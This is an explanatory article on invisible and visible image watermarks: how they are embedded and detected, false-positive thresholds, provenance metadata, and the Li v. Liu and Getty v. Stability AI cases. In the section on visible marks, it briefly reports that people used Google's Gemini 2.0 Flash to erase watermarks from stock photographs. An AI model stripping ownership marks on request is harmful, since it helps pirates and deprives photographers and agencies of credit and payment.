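# Watermarking images against copying, piracy and surrogate models

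## How images are taken and what a watermark can prove

An image watermark is a visible or invisible signal placed in a picture so that a matching detector can find it later. Picture agencies stamp visible marks across their previews. Companies that run image generators add invisible ones to their models' output, partly to disclose that a picture is AI-generated and partly to trace it if somebody misuses it. Both kinds of mark are meant to stay with the picture after its maker releases it.

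The weaknesses of other ways to establish where a picture came from explain much of the interest in watermarks. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach signed metadata to a file to record its origin and edits. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image* that this metadata is often lost by accident and that anyone can remove it deliberately. Detection software instead looks for traces left by image generators and needs no help from whoever made the picture. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media*, call this a passive defence and watermarking, which happens before release, a proactive one. A passive detector may reveal that AI produced a picture, but usually not which service or customer was involved. Gowal and colleagues consider visible watermarks ineffective against modern neural networks,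 so most recent research concerns invisible ones.

### Reposting, piracy and training

In the simplest kind of copying, reposting, somebody takes the file and publishes it. A travel blog might run a photographer's picture of a harbour without credit or payment. Generated pictures spread the same way. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, describe how an account named Bloomberg Feed posted a synthetic image of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023. Several established media accounts shared it, and the stock market briefly reacted. The useful fact in such a case is the picture's origin, regardless of who owns it.

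A pirate removes whatever identifies the owner and then reuses the picture. For example, a pirate might crop an agency's name off a stock photograph and sell the rest as posters. Yang and colleagues imagine a thief who has never used a particular image generator but takes its images and claims the copyright in them.

Developers also copy images to train models on them. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, describe how model builders collect pictures from the internet, sometimes without the owners' permission, and how the finished models can reproduce some of those pictures almost exactly. Training can also target a particular object. With a technique called DreamBooth, a user can fine-tune an existing generator (train it further) on only a few pictures of an object and then produce new pictures of it in other scenes. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025),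 in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, note that some developers avoid the expense of collecting a dataset by training on another model's output. A model that learns to imitate another in this way is called a surrogate model. Training is harder to trace than reposting or piracy because outsiders may see only the new model's pictures and never the copied ones.

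Yang and colleagues give names to most of the parties. Alice is the model provider, who trains a generator and lets customers use it online without releasing the model itself. Bob is an honest user. Carol is the thief. Trudy is a customer who makes deepfakes or infringing pictures and alters them to avoid being traced. The other parties are the owner of a natural image, such as a photographer, and the trainer of a surrogate model. Their interests conflict even when nobody steals anything. Ren and colleagues contrast the US Copyright Office, which in 2023 refused to register Midjourney-made images in a graphic novel, with OpenAI, whose terms give users ownership of what they generate.

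### Encoder, channel and detector

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermarking system as an encoder, a channel and a detector. The encoder hides a string of bits, called the payload, in a picture by making changes too small to see, often using a secret key. The channel is everything that happens to the picture between marking and checking. Websites recompress it, people crop or brighten it, and an adversary may try to destroy the mark. The detector then reads the bits back, compares them with the expected payload and accepts the picture if enough of them match.

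In many recent systems, the encoder and the detector's reading network are neural networks that developers train together. In rough outline, the encoder in *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) adds a faint pattern to the picture, and software then crops or resizes the result at random and sometimes applies JPEG compression. The reading network reads the payload from the altered picture, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its errors. The networks learn to put the mark where it will survive at least the kinds of damage that the developers included.

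This describes a post-hoc watermark, which an encoder adds to a finished image. With an in-generation watermark, the generator produces the mark as it makes the image. Where the mark can enter depends on how the generator works.

A latent diffusion model turns noise into a compressed representation of an image and then decodes that into pixels. Its developers first train a pair of networks, one to compress a picture into a small grid of numbers (the latent representation) and one to turn the grid back into a picture. They then mix the latent version $z$ of each training image with random noise $\epsilon$:

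$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ runs from 1, a clean latent, down to 0, pure noise. Another network learns to predict the noise in the mixture, which helps to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps, guided by a text prompt, and decodes the result. Stable Diffusion works this way. The provider can hide a message in the choice of starting noise, because running the process approximately backwards from a finished picture gives an estimate of that noise. The provider can also use the decoder to add a mark. Fernandez and colleagues discarded their watermark encoder after training and fine-tuned the decoder of a latent diffusion model until every picture it produced carried the same 48-bit payload. The fine-tuning took fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics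 processor.

Autoregressive image models are closer to language models. They treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, each an entry in a fixed visual codebook, and learn the probability of each token given the ones before it. The model samples one token at a time, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Early versions generated the picture row by row. Meintz and colleagues explain that some newer ones first predict a coarse version of the whole image, then increasingly fine ones. The provider can mark such pictures by biasing the model towards some tokens and away from others.

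### Invisible, robust, and long enough to be useful

Wherever the mark is added, its designer has to balance three demands: it should be invisible, survive the channel and carry enough bits. Gowal and colleagues observe that the last two would be trivial to meet if the mark could be visible. An invisible mark has only a faint signal, and each bit gets a small share of it. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) examines systems that spread the payload over the picture as a pattern of blocks. In these systems, a longer payload leaves a smaller block for each bit, which damage can wipe out more easily.

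In measurements, larger payloads have reduced both image quality and robustness. When Pandit (2026), in *BiSLW*, raised the payload of a latent watermark from 32 to 128 bits, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely the marked picture matches the unmarked one, fell from 38.82 to 36.34 decibels. This means about 1.8 times as much squared pixel error. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024 bits, and PixelSeal, which carries 256, on a set of small photographs. After JPEG compression, 78.9% of ChunkySeal's bits survived, compared with 98.0% of PixelSeal's.

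A message may be unreadable even when a high share of its bits are correct. Across the whole benchmark, PixelSeal kept 98.8% of its bits after compression, but all 256 were correct in only 31.8% of the images. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been nearer 5%, so the errors must be concentrated in the difficult images. TrustMark, which uses some of its capacity for an error-correcting code, recovered the exact payload every time.

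The number of bits a watermark needs depends on its use. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) limits its message to 32 bits, enough for about four billion different values, to help the mark survive ordinary sharing on social networks. Its detector can read the message from a tenth of a 256-by-256-pixel image. Watermarks can probably carry more. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) presents a design with about 2.5 times PixelSeal's capacity at broadly similar image quality, and attributes the gap to earlier systems' wasteful use of the available space.

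### When enough bits match

A watermark detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that it flags as marked, and its true positive rate is the share of marked images that it flags. A looser detection threshold raises both, so researchers usually fix the false positive rate and report the resulting true positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, a true positive rate of 1% is no better than chance. Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that the detector reads correctly, and random guessing would score about 50%.

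On a large platform, the false positive rate has to be tiny. The best passive detector that Fernandez and colleagues knew of in 2023 caught half of all generated images while flagging about one natural image in a hundred. A site that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag about ten million of them daily and still miss half of the generated ones. Their watermark caught 99% of unedited generated images at a calculated false positive rate of one in a billion, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression.

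Their 48-bit payload shows where such small numbers come from. Suppose that the detector accepts a picture when at least 41 of the 48 bits match. A marked picture can then lose seven bits on its travels and still pass. For an unmarked picture, suppose that the bits the detector reads are 48 fair coin flips. The chance that 41 or more of them happen to match is

$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i} = \frac{87{,}825{,}941}{281{,}474{,}976{,}710{,}656} \approx 3.1\times 10^{-7}$$

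or about 3 in 10 million. With a threshold of 40 it would be 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate under one in a million. (It has to go up when the detector compares the picture with the payloads of many accounts: to 44 for a thousand of them.) A longer payload can make up for more reading errors. By the reckoning in *Video Seal* (2024), 90% bit accuracy on 64 bits is about as strong as 80% on 128.

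The weak point is the assumption that the bits a detector reads from an unmarked image behave like coin flips. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) notes that earlier work commonly assumes this, but the bits from real detectors do not behave that way. When Fernandez and colleagues ran their detector on unmarked images, one of the 48 bits came out as 1 about 95% of the time. After they added a correction step, the most lopsided bit still averaged 0.68. They then checked the formula against 1.4 million ordinary photographs, using ten random payloads, and the calculated and observed rates agreed closely.

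That check averaged over the ten payloads, which can hide a bad one. If nine keys in ten never raise a false alarm and the tenth flags 10% of unmarked pictures, the average is only 1%, but a provider using the tenth key still gets the 10% rate. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 keys for each of three image watermarks at an advertised false positive rate of 1%. For Stable Signature, the key is the payload. On the worst of their image collections, 11.9% of its keys flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked pictures. A payload that happens to agree with the detector's own bias will match too often on every picture.

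Setting the threshold requires running the detector, with the actual key, on many unmarked real images to see how high they score. The choice of images matters. Dao and colleagues calibrated on everyday photographs, which corrected the false-alarm rate on other everyday photographs but made it worse on chest X-rays. The share of bad keys on the worst collection rose from 11.9% to 26.4% for Stable Signature, and from 4.8% to 40.1% for Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise.

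A provider who cannot predict what people will upload can instead set a much stricter threshold than the formula requires. To promise a false positive rate of $\alpha$, Dao and colleagues set the threshold for $\alpha^2/4$, which is 0.0025% when the promised rate is 1%. No key then exceeded the 1.5% limit, and the detectors caught at most 0.1 percentage points fewer marked images. In the 48-bit example, this raises the threshold from 33 matching bits to 39, which a lightly edited picture should still reach. For a promised rate of one in a million, the same rule would raise it from 41 to 47, allowing only one wrong bit.

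### Four different claims

Strictly, a match is evidence only that the picture went through a particular encoder with a particular payload. People generally want to conclude more than that, and four conclusions are easy to confuse.

A watermark match can show that a picture is AI-generated if the provider marks only the images it generates. The lack of a match shows very little, because the picture may come from a generator that adds no mark or may have lost its mark after it was generated.

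A watermark can also be used to show that a certain service or account made an image. Fernandez and colleagues separate the questions "Is it generated by my model?" and "Who generated this image?". A provider can answer the first with a single mark shared by all its output. The second requires a different payload for each account and a record of which account got which. Even then, the provider learns only which account was used, and someone other than the account holder may have typed the prompt.

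Yang and colleagues seem to claim too much when they treat a successful match as evidence that the provider rightfully owns the copyright. Whether anyone owns a generated picture is a legal question that a watermark cannot settle. A watermark cannot settle who owns a photograph either, because a thief can run an encoder over a stolen picture as easily as its owner can. A forger can also put someone else's watermark on an image that person never marked. A photographer who relies on a watermark will also want dated records or the original file.

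The last claim is that somebody used the picture to train a certain model. To support it, the detector has to find the mark in new images the model generates. This works only if the watermark is radioactive, meaning that it carries over into the outputs of a model trained on marked images. *HMARK* (2025) reports detecting such a watermark with 98.57% accuracy, and reading 95.07% of its bits correctly, in the output of a diffusion model fine-tuned on marked images. Fine-tuning on marked images is a favourable case, though. When a photographer's few pictures are among the millions in a large training set, the trace is much fainter.

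## A generated picture reposted without credit: Li v. Liu

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court heard a dispute over a picture that someone had published on one Chinese platform. A few days later, a copy appeared on another platform without the first platform's mark. Because software had generated the picture, the court first had to decide whether the person who made it had any rights in it.

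### How Li made and lost track of the picture

Li, the plaintiff, generated the picture on 24 February 2023 with a free package for running Stable Diffusion. (One English translation gives 2 April in one place, which would be a month after the repost, but the Chinese text and a second English version, the Beijing Internet Court's *A Civil Judgment* (2023), give the February date.) Li loaded a model for portraits of Asian women and a smaller add-on that adjusted its style. The prompt described an ultra-realistic colour photograph of a "japan idol" with reddish-brown plaits, outdoors in evening light. A much longer negative prompt listed what the picture should not contain, including cartoons, extra fingers, signatures and watermarks. Li wrote only the first few terms of that list and copied the rest from an online forum.

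Li also set a random seed, 2692150200. The seed fixes the noise the model starts from, so the same software with the same seed and settings should produce the same picture again. This allowed Li to repeat the process on video for the court. After the first picture, Li reduced the weight of the add-on to 0.75, then lowered the seed by one, then added words such as "shy" and "cool pose". The fourth picture was the one in dispute.

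Li posted the picture on the social media platform Xiaohongshu (Little Red Book) on 26 February, with a hashtag for AI illustration. On 2 March Liu, a blogger with about 46,000 followers on the publishing platform Baijiahao, used it to illustrate a poem called "Love in March, in the Peach Blossoms". Under the poem Liu wrote that the pictures came from the internet, and offered to delete them and apologise if they infringed anyone's rights. Li sued for a public apology and 5,000 yuan, about $700.

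### What the court decided

The court accepted that Stable Diffusion had drawn practically all the lines and colours, but found that Li had contributed by choosing how to present the woman, which prompt words to use and in what order, which settings to change, and which result to keep. The judges compared this with photography, where a camera produces the image but the photographer's choices can still earn copyright. The model could not be the author, because Chinese law allows only people and organisations to be authors. Its developers had made a tool and claimed no rights in its output under their licence, so the court recognised Li as the author. It added that Li had a duty to disclose the use of AI, which the hashtag satisfied.

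A picture downloaded from Xiaohongshu is marked with the platform's name and the poster's user number. Li submitted a video of such a download. Liu's copy had no mark, and Liu could not say where the copy came from or remember removing a mark, so the court concluded that Liu had removed it. The platform had assigned the user number, but it corresponded to Li's account and Li had chosen it as a signature, so removing it violated Li's right to be credited as the author. Publishing the picture without permission violated a separate right to make it available online.

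The court's conclusion that Liu removed the watermark is open to doubt, since Liu may have found the picture on a third website after somebody else had cropped it. The conclusion is fairly well supported only because pictures downloaded from Xiaohongshu normally carry the mark. If only some copies carried it, its absence would have been very weak evidence of removal.

An intact mark would not have proved authorship either, because if Liu had posted a copy on Xiaohongshu, downloads of it would presumably have carried Liu's number. To prove authorship, Li relied on the original file and the video of the process.

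The court ordered Liu to publish an apology for at least 24 hours and pay 500 yuan, the lowest sum the copyright statute allowed. Liu had offered evidence that AI pictures were nearly worthless, including an advertisement for more than 12,000 pictures of women for 9.9 yuan in total. The judges did not accept that those pictures were comparable to Li's, but had no better way to price his. Neither side appealed, so the judgment became final, according to ciplawyer.cn (2024).

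### Would another court agree?

Chinese courts have since decided similar cases both ways. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a court in Changshu protected a Midjourney picture of half a heart floating on water, which its maker had refined in Photoshop. A court in Zhangjiagang, in the same province, ruled against a designer who had posted three Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs with their prompts. After licensing talks failed, the defendant used the prompts to generate similar designs and sold chairs based on them. According to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the judges found too little human input in pictures made in a single round of prompting. They also relied on the designer's failure to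 reproduce the pictures in Midjourney. The designer lost on appeal.

Li had revised the picture and the chair designer had not, which may be enough to reconcile the results. The test of reproducing the picture is harder to defend, because a Stable Diffusion user who made all of Li's choices but didn't note the seed could still fail it.

Record-keeping also decided a later case in the Beijing Internet Court. Zhou claimed to have created a picture of a cat pendant but had no records from the time. As China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains, Zhou offered a later simulation based on the software's description of the finished picture. The court rejected this, and an appeal court agreed. Li's video was also a later reconstruction, but it used the original settings and ended with the disputed picture.

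A court also refused to recognize copyright in the prompts themselves. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) describes a plaintiff who found near-copies of six Midjourney pictures on Xiaohongshu and an account that had entered the same prompts. A watermark in the plaintiff's pictures would not have helped here or in the chair case, because new pictures generated from the same prompts do not contain the old pictures' watermark.

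China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes in September 2026. They leave open whether AI-generated content can have copyright, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026).

The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register Li's picture. Its January 2025 report on copyrightability concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result, and that revising them repeatedly does not change this. Revising the prompt and settings was most of what Li did. Lowering the seed by one, as Li did, illustrates the Office's point, because it swaps one random starting noise for another and nobody can predict the effect. The best counterargument is that Li saw each result and chose among them, as a photographer may choose one frame from a hundred. The Office's view, though,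 is that choosing an output does not amount to creating what is in it.

The Office does protect human work that it can identify in a picture. In early 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made entirely of AI-generated material, after Kent Keirsey of the company Invoke sent the Office a video of the process. It based the protection on Keirsey's selection, arrangement and coordination of the pieces, as PetaPixel's *Chinese Court Rules That AI Image Has Copyright Protection* (2025) reports.

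*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the best-known American case, conflicts with *Li v. Liu* less than it seems to. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* recounts that Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture with a machine as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left that ruling in place without deciding the question itself. The Beijing judges also said that a model cannot be an author. Thaler claimed no creative contribution of his own, so the American courts did not have to decide how much would have been enough.

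The same picture may therefore have a copyright owner in China but not in the United States. In either country, a watermark containing Li's user number would link a copy to Li's account. An editor could use that link to check where the picture came from, and a platform could use it to enforce a rule about credit, whether or not anyone owned the copyright.

### What a platform does to a file

Liu's copy lacked a visible mark, which Li said Liu had cut off. Information about a picture's origin can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. A platform typically decodes an upload into pixels, shrinks it to a few standard sizes and compresses each version again. Magnet Forensics' *Getting to the source*, using video as its example, explains that platforms build a new file without the old metadata, rather than deleting the metadata from the original file. A screenshot has much the same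 effect, since the phone saves what is on the screen as a new picture.

A watermark in the pixels does get into the new file, but in a damaged state. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, which blurs any fine pattern. JPEG compression then rounds off what remains. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to finely striped. For each pattern it keeps the strength $c$ only to the nearest multiple of a step size $q$:

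$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

Suppose the strength is 35 and the step is 16. The compressed file will store 32. If a watermark had raised the strength to 38, the file would still store 32, and that part of the mark would be lost. Raising it to 41 would give 48, so the mark would survive, but a change that large is easier to see. A robust watermark makes small changes to many patterns, so that some of them reach the next step. Heavier compression uses larger steps, so fewer changes survive.

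### Signed metadata and how it gets lost

Content Credentials, by contrast, leave the pixels unchanged. They store signed metadata in a manifest, which can also record any use of AI, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The camera or program that makes the file writes the manifest's statements and computes a hash of the image data, a short string that changes if even one pixel does. It then signs the statements and the hash with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If either check fails, someone has changed the picture or the statements since signing.

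A signer can put a valid signature on a false statement, so *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) goes too far in saying that the signature assures the accuracy of the signed information. Even truthful credentials cover only the file's history. They do not establish that the picture represents real events truthfully, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out.

The manifest normally sits in the file alongside the picture data. When a platform builds a new file without the manifest, nothing in the pixels links the copy to it. The copy is then indistinguishable from a picture that never had credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* notes that deterring removal would mean treating every picture without credentials as suspicious. This would be unfair to most photographers today, because most pictures never had credentials. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing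 and Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2018 study by the company Imatag, which found copyright metadata on only 3% of images on the internet.

To solve the problem, a platform has to sign a new manifest that records the change and refers to the earlier one. Copying the old manifest across is not enough, because its hash will not match the resized picture. The standard also allows a "soft binding", which is a fingerprint computed from the picture's content or a watermark placed in it. If the file loses its manifest, software can use the soft binding to look up a copy, provided that somebody kept one in a database.

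### Which platforms show or keep the information

Three recent audits tested what platforms do with such signals. In October 2025 the publication Indicator put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, 15 of which carried machine-readable signals. They uploaded the files in September 2026 and looked for labels after 24 hours.

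| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March audit | Labelled by September, Rijsbosch and colleagues | Images only, Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 | 8 of 9 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 | 4 of 9 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 | 4 of 9 |
| YouTube | roughly half | 5 of 8 | not tested |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested | not tested |

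Instagram may have improved a great deal between March and September, but the audits used different tools and the second was small. TikTok's failure to label either of the two OpenAI files is hard to excuse, because both carried Content Credentials, which TikTok names as one of its detection methods. Other misses come from competing standards. Meta's generator records AI use in a different metadata field, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that Instagram recognised some of the generator's images when LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

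A platform can also read the credentials, show a label and then remove the credentials from the file. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it, which for images meant TikTok and X. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers could read. Google's checker detects an invisible watermark, SynthID. TikTok consistently added its own signals to the files it had labelled, and some of the YouTube downloads contained Content Credentials. On the other platforms, the label was mostly on the page and not in the downloaded file. Someone who copied a labelled picture from one site to another, as Liu may have done, would usually get a file that had lost its metadata.

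### Credit information under US law

American law protects some of this information separately from the picture. Section 1202 of the US copyright statute calls it copyright management information, which covers the title, the names of the author and owner, the terms of use, and numbers or symbols that refer to any of these. In *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* (2011), a federal appeals court applied the section to a photographer's printed credit, which a radio station had left out when it put a magazine photograph online. A watermark payload that stands for the owner's name plausibly qualifies too.

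A claimant must prove that the picture has copyright and that the credit information accompanied it. The claimant must also prove that the defendant intentionally removed or altered that information without permission, or distributed copies knowing that someone else had. The defendant must have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal an infringement. Under a separate rule, people who add false information, such as their own name, are liable only if they know it is false and intend to assist or hide infringement. Successful claimants can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, far more than the 500 yuan awarded to Li.

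Li would probably have lost such a claim. Without copyright in the picture, there would have been no infringement to conceal. Even with copyright, Li would have needed evidence of what Liu knew, and the Beijing court had inferred the removal largely from Liu's inability to explain the missing mark. Liu's note admitting that the pictures came from the internet would also have made it harder to argue that Liu intended to hide something.

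The knowledge requirement also protects companies whose software routinely discards metadata. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), real-estate photographers sued a company whose software had stripped the metadata from their pictures. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because the photographers could not show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that removing the metadata would lead to infringement.

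## Stock photographs copied into a generator: Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, one of the world's largest picture agencies, displays its name across every photograph on its websites. In 2022, people using Stable Diffusion began to get pictures with a distorted version of that name on them. Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the generator, first in London and then in the United States, alleging in both cases that it had trained on millions of Getty's photographs without permission. Unlike Liu, who had reposted a single picture, Stability was accused of copying pictures to build a product that makes new ones.

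### Previews, licences and piracy

*Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes how image libraries sell pictures through licences and subscriptions. Customers need to see a picture before they pay for it, so Getty lets anyone download a marked preview. As the High Court of England and Wales explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the preview has a translucent grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock, Getty's other library, and, on still photographs, the photographer's name underneath. Only customers who buy a licence get a copy without the banner.

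The banner leaves the picture clear enough to judge but too defaced to publish. It also advertises the agency and credits the photographer. Some people publish the preview with the banner still on it, which makes the copying obvious, while others remove the banner first.

A pirate can also wait for a paying customer to publish the clean copy. If a newspaper licenses a photograph of a football match and prints the credit in the caption, a betting site can copy the photograph without the caption. The agency then has to search for the picture itself. Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions* notes that search tools can now find images that have been online for a decade, but still miss infringements. After that long, an honest publisher may no longer have the records to prove that it had permission. An invisible watermark with a different payload for each customer would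 at least show whose copy the pirate took.

### Why the visible mark protects less than it did

Removing a banner by hand used to take enough skill and time that buying a licence was often easier. In 2017, Tali Dekel and colleagues at Google showed in *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks* that software could automatically remove the marks from agencies' previews, because each agency stamped the same mark on every picture. The researchers found that small random changes to the mark's shape made it harder to remove cleanly, and the agency Shutterstock responded by varying its marks from one picture to the next.

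This helps against software that needs many examples of one mark. General image editors don't need them, because they have learned what photographs usually look like and can fill in what a mark covers. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that people were using Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash model to erase marks from stock photographs, including Getty's. Google said that using its tools to infringe copyright violated its terms of service and that it was monitoring the release. According to the same report, models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused such requests, but these refusals do little to protect photographs if another company's editor will remove the marks.

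The visible mark no longer makes piracy difficult, but it still deters people who copy carelessly, and someone who has removed it will find it harder to plead ignorance.

### From the web to the training set

All versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit organisation LAION announced in March 2022. It contains 5.85 billion pairs of web addresses and captions, which LAION took from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The dataset contains no pictures, so developers have to download them from the listed addresses to train a model. The High Court records that Stability's process stored the pictures on rented Amazon servers and then made temporary copies in the memory of the graphics processors.

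Getty's pictures are useful for training image generators because they come with detailed captions. Stability admitted that one English-language part of the dataset listed about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites, and that Stability had trained on at least some of Getty's images. The judge, Joanna Smith, declined to say how many. A picture's presence in the list did not prove that the model was trained on it, since developers filtered the list before training.

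In a separate dispute in Germany, a stock photographer sued the organisation for compiling the dataset. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice will rule on 17 December 2026.

University researchers in Munich developed the first version of Stable Diffusion with computing power from Stability. Soon after its release in August 2022, users noticed watermarks in its pictures that they had not asked for. One user warned Stability's chief executive that prompts containing "vector art" very frequently produced pictures with a repeated iStock mark. Another user told Getty that one prompt gave an iStock mark more than half the time and asked whether it was legal to use the pictures. With version 2.1, a request for a Japanese temple garden produced something like Getty's grey banner in about half the results.

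### Why a generator reproduces a mark

In the notation used earlier, training adjusts the model's noise-predicting network to reduce the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $c$ is the caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise $\epsilon$. Squared error is smallest when the network predicts an average over all the possibilities that fit the noisy picture and the caption. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore gives an estimate of the average clean picture:

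$$\hat{z} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid z_t, c]$$

Suppose that 30% of the training pictures with captions like "news photo" have the same banner in the same place. When generation starts, the picture is almost pure noise, so the model's best estimate of the finished picture is close to the average of all those training pictures. The faces and buildings blur together because they differ, while the banner stays in place at about 30% strength. As the model removes noise, chance tips the picture towards having a banner or not, and the model sharpens whichever is emerging. A model that had learned this collection perfectly would put a banner on about 30% of the news photos it generates.

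Hany Farid, Getty's technical expert, and Thomas Brox, Stability's, largely agreed on the cause. They told the High Court that the marks appeared because the model had trained on pictures containing them. How often a mark appeared depended on the prompt and on how common the mark was in the training data. The experts cited a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, in which diffusion models memorised individual pictures that occurred between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data. To learn a mark separately from the picture under it, a model probably has to train on many different pictures with that mark. If it trained repeatedly on one marked picture, it would memorise the whole picture.

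A banner on a large share of the training pictures is a general pattern, like the green of football pitches, so better training would not remove it. The experts called its appearance in generated images memorisation, a term that usually means a failure to learn general patterns. In February 2023 a Stability engineer said in an internal chat that clear watermarks were to be expected because they were in half of the data.

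The remedy is to take marked pictures out of the training set. From version 1.2, the developers filtered out pictures rated more likely than not to have a watermark, but enough marked pictures got through for the problem to continue. In March 2023, while preparing a later model, SD XL, Stability's staff called the marks a reason to delay the launch and did more to remove marked pictures. That seems to have worked. Getty's 2,600 attempts to get a mark out of SD XL and another late version, 1.6, with prompts designed for the purpose, all failed. Its other experiments produced one marked picture from SD XL and three from version 1.6.

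### How common were the marks?

Neither side had a good measure of how often the marks appeared. Getty relied on 16 to 22 marked pictures from each of five early versions of the generator. Many of the prompts were Getty's own captions or rewordings of them, and the experts agreed that these prompts probably made marks look more common than they were. Farid and Brox treated the experiment as proof that marks could appear, but did not estimate how often they did.

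Stability took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection, generated 4,000 pictures with each of four versions of its model, and found no watermarks. The experts thought this test probably understated how often watermarks appear, because the collection leaned towards artists' prompts.

Even a fair test of that size would leave room for many marked pictures. Suppose that a mark appears once in 10,000 pictures and that each picture is an independent draw. The chance of finding none in 4,000 is

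$$(1-0.0001)^{4000} \approx 0.67$$

so a clean result would be the likeliest outcome. By October 2022, according to Stability's chief executive, users of the company's website DreamStudio had made more than 170 million pictures. At one in 10,000, about 17,000 of those would have had a mark.

### What was left of the London case

Getty dropped most of its copyright case shortly before closing arguments in June 2025. It gave up the claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence that anyone had trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. It also gave up its claim that some generated pictures copied its photographs, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, along with a related claim about its database. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that a later order expressly says the court did not rule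 on the abandoned copyright claim. The case therefore does not establish that a company may train a model on Getty's photographs in Britain.

For its trade mark claim, Getty first had to show that each version of Stable Diffusion had given at least one user in the UK a picture with a mark. One user was enough because Stability had not argued that a small number of marks should be ignored. In November 2025 the High Court found that Getty had shown this for Getty and iStock marks in the version 1 models, and for Getty marks in the version 2 models. There was no evidence of ordinary users getting marks from SD XL or version 1.6.

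The judge then looked at individual pictures, because some marks were too garbled to mislead anyone. She found infringement in clear iStock marks from version 1 and in a Getty mark over one of the Japanese temple gardens from version 2.1. She thought many users would assume that Stability had trained its model under a licence from Getty. That would have been a reasonable assumption, since Getty launched its own generator in 2023, trained on its licensed library.

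The judge described her findings in Getty's favour as "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Stability was not responsible for copies of version 1 that people downloaded from the Munich researchers' pages, and Getty failed to prove damage to its trade marks' reputation or distinctiveness.

### Are the model's weights a copy?

The remaining copyright claim concerned the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" in the course of business. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported or dealt in the model, that the model was both an "article" and an infringing copy, and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

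Getty relied on a rule that treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Making the weights required copying Getty's photographs. Getty did not argue that the weights contained the photographs, and on its reading of the rule they did not have to. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* recounts Stability's reply that the model contained only learned parameters and no images.

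According to Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge agreed with Getty that something intangible, such as software, could be an article, partly because the statute already recognises electronic copies. But she held that an article can be an infringing copy only if it is a copy, and that the weights had never stored one.

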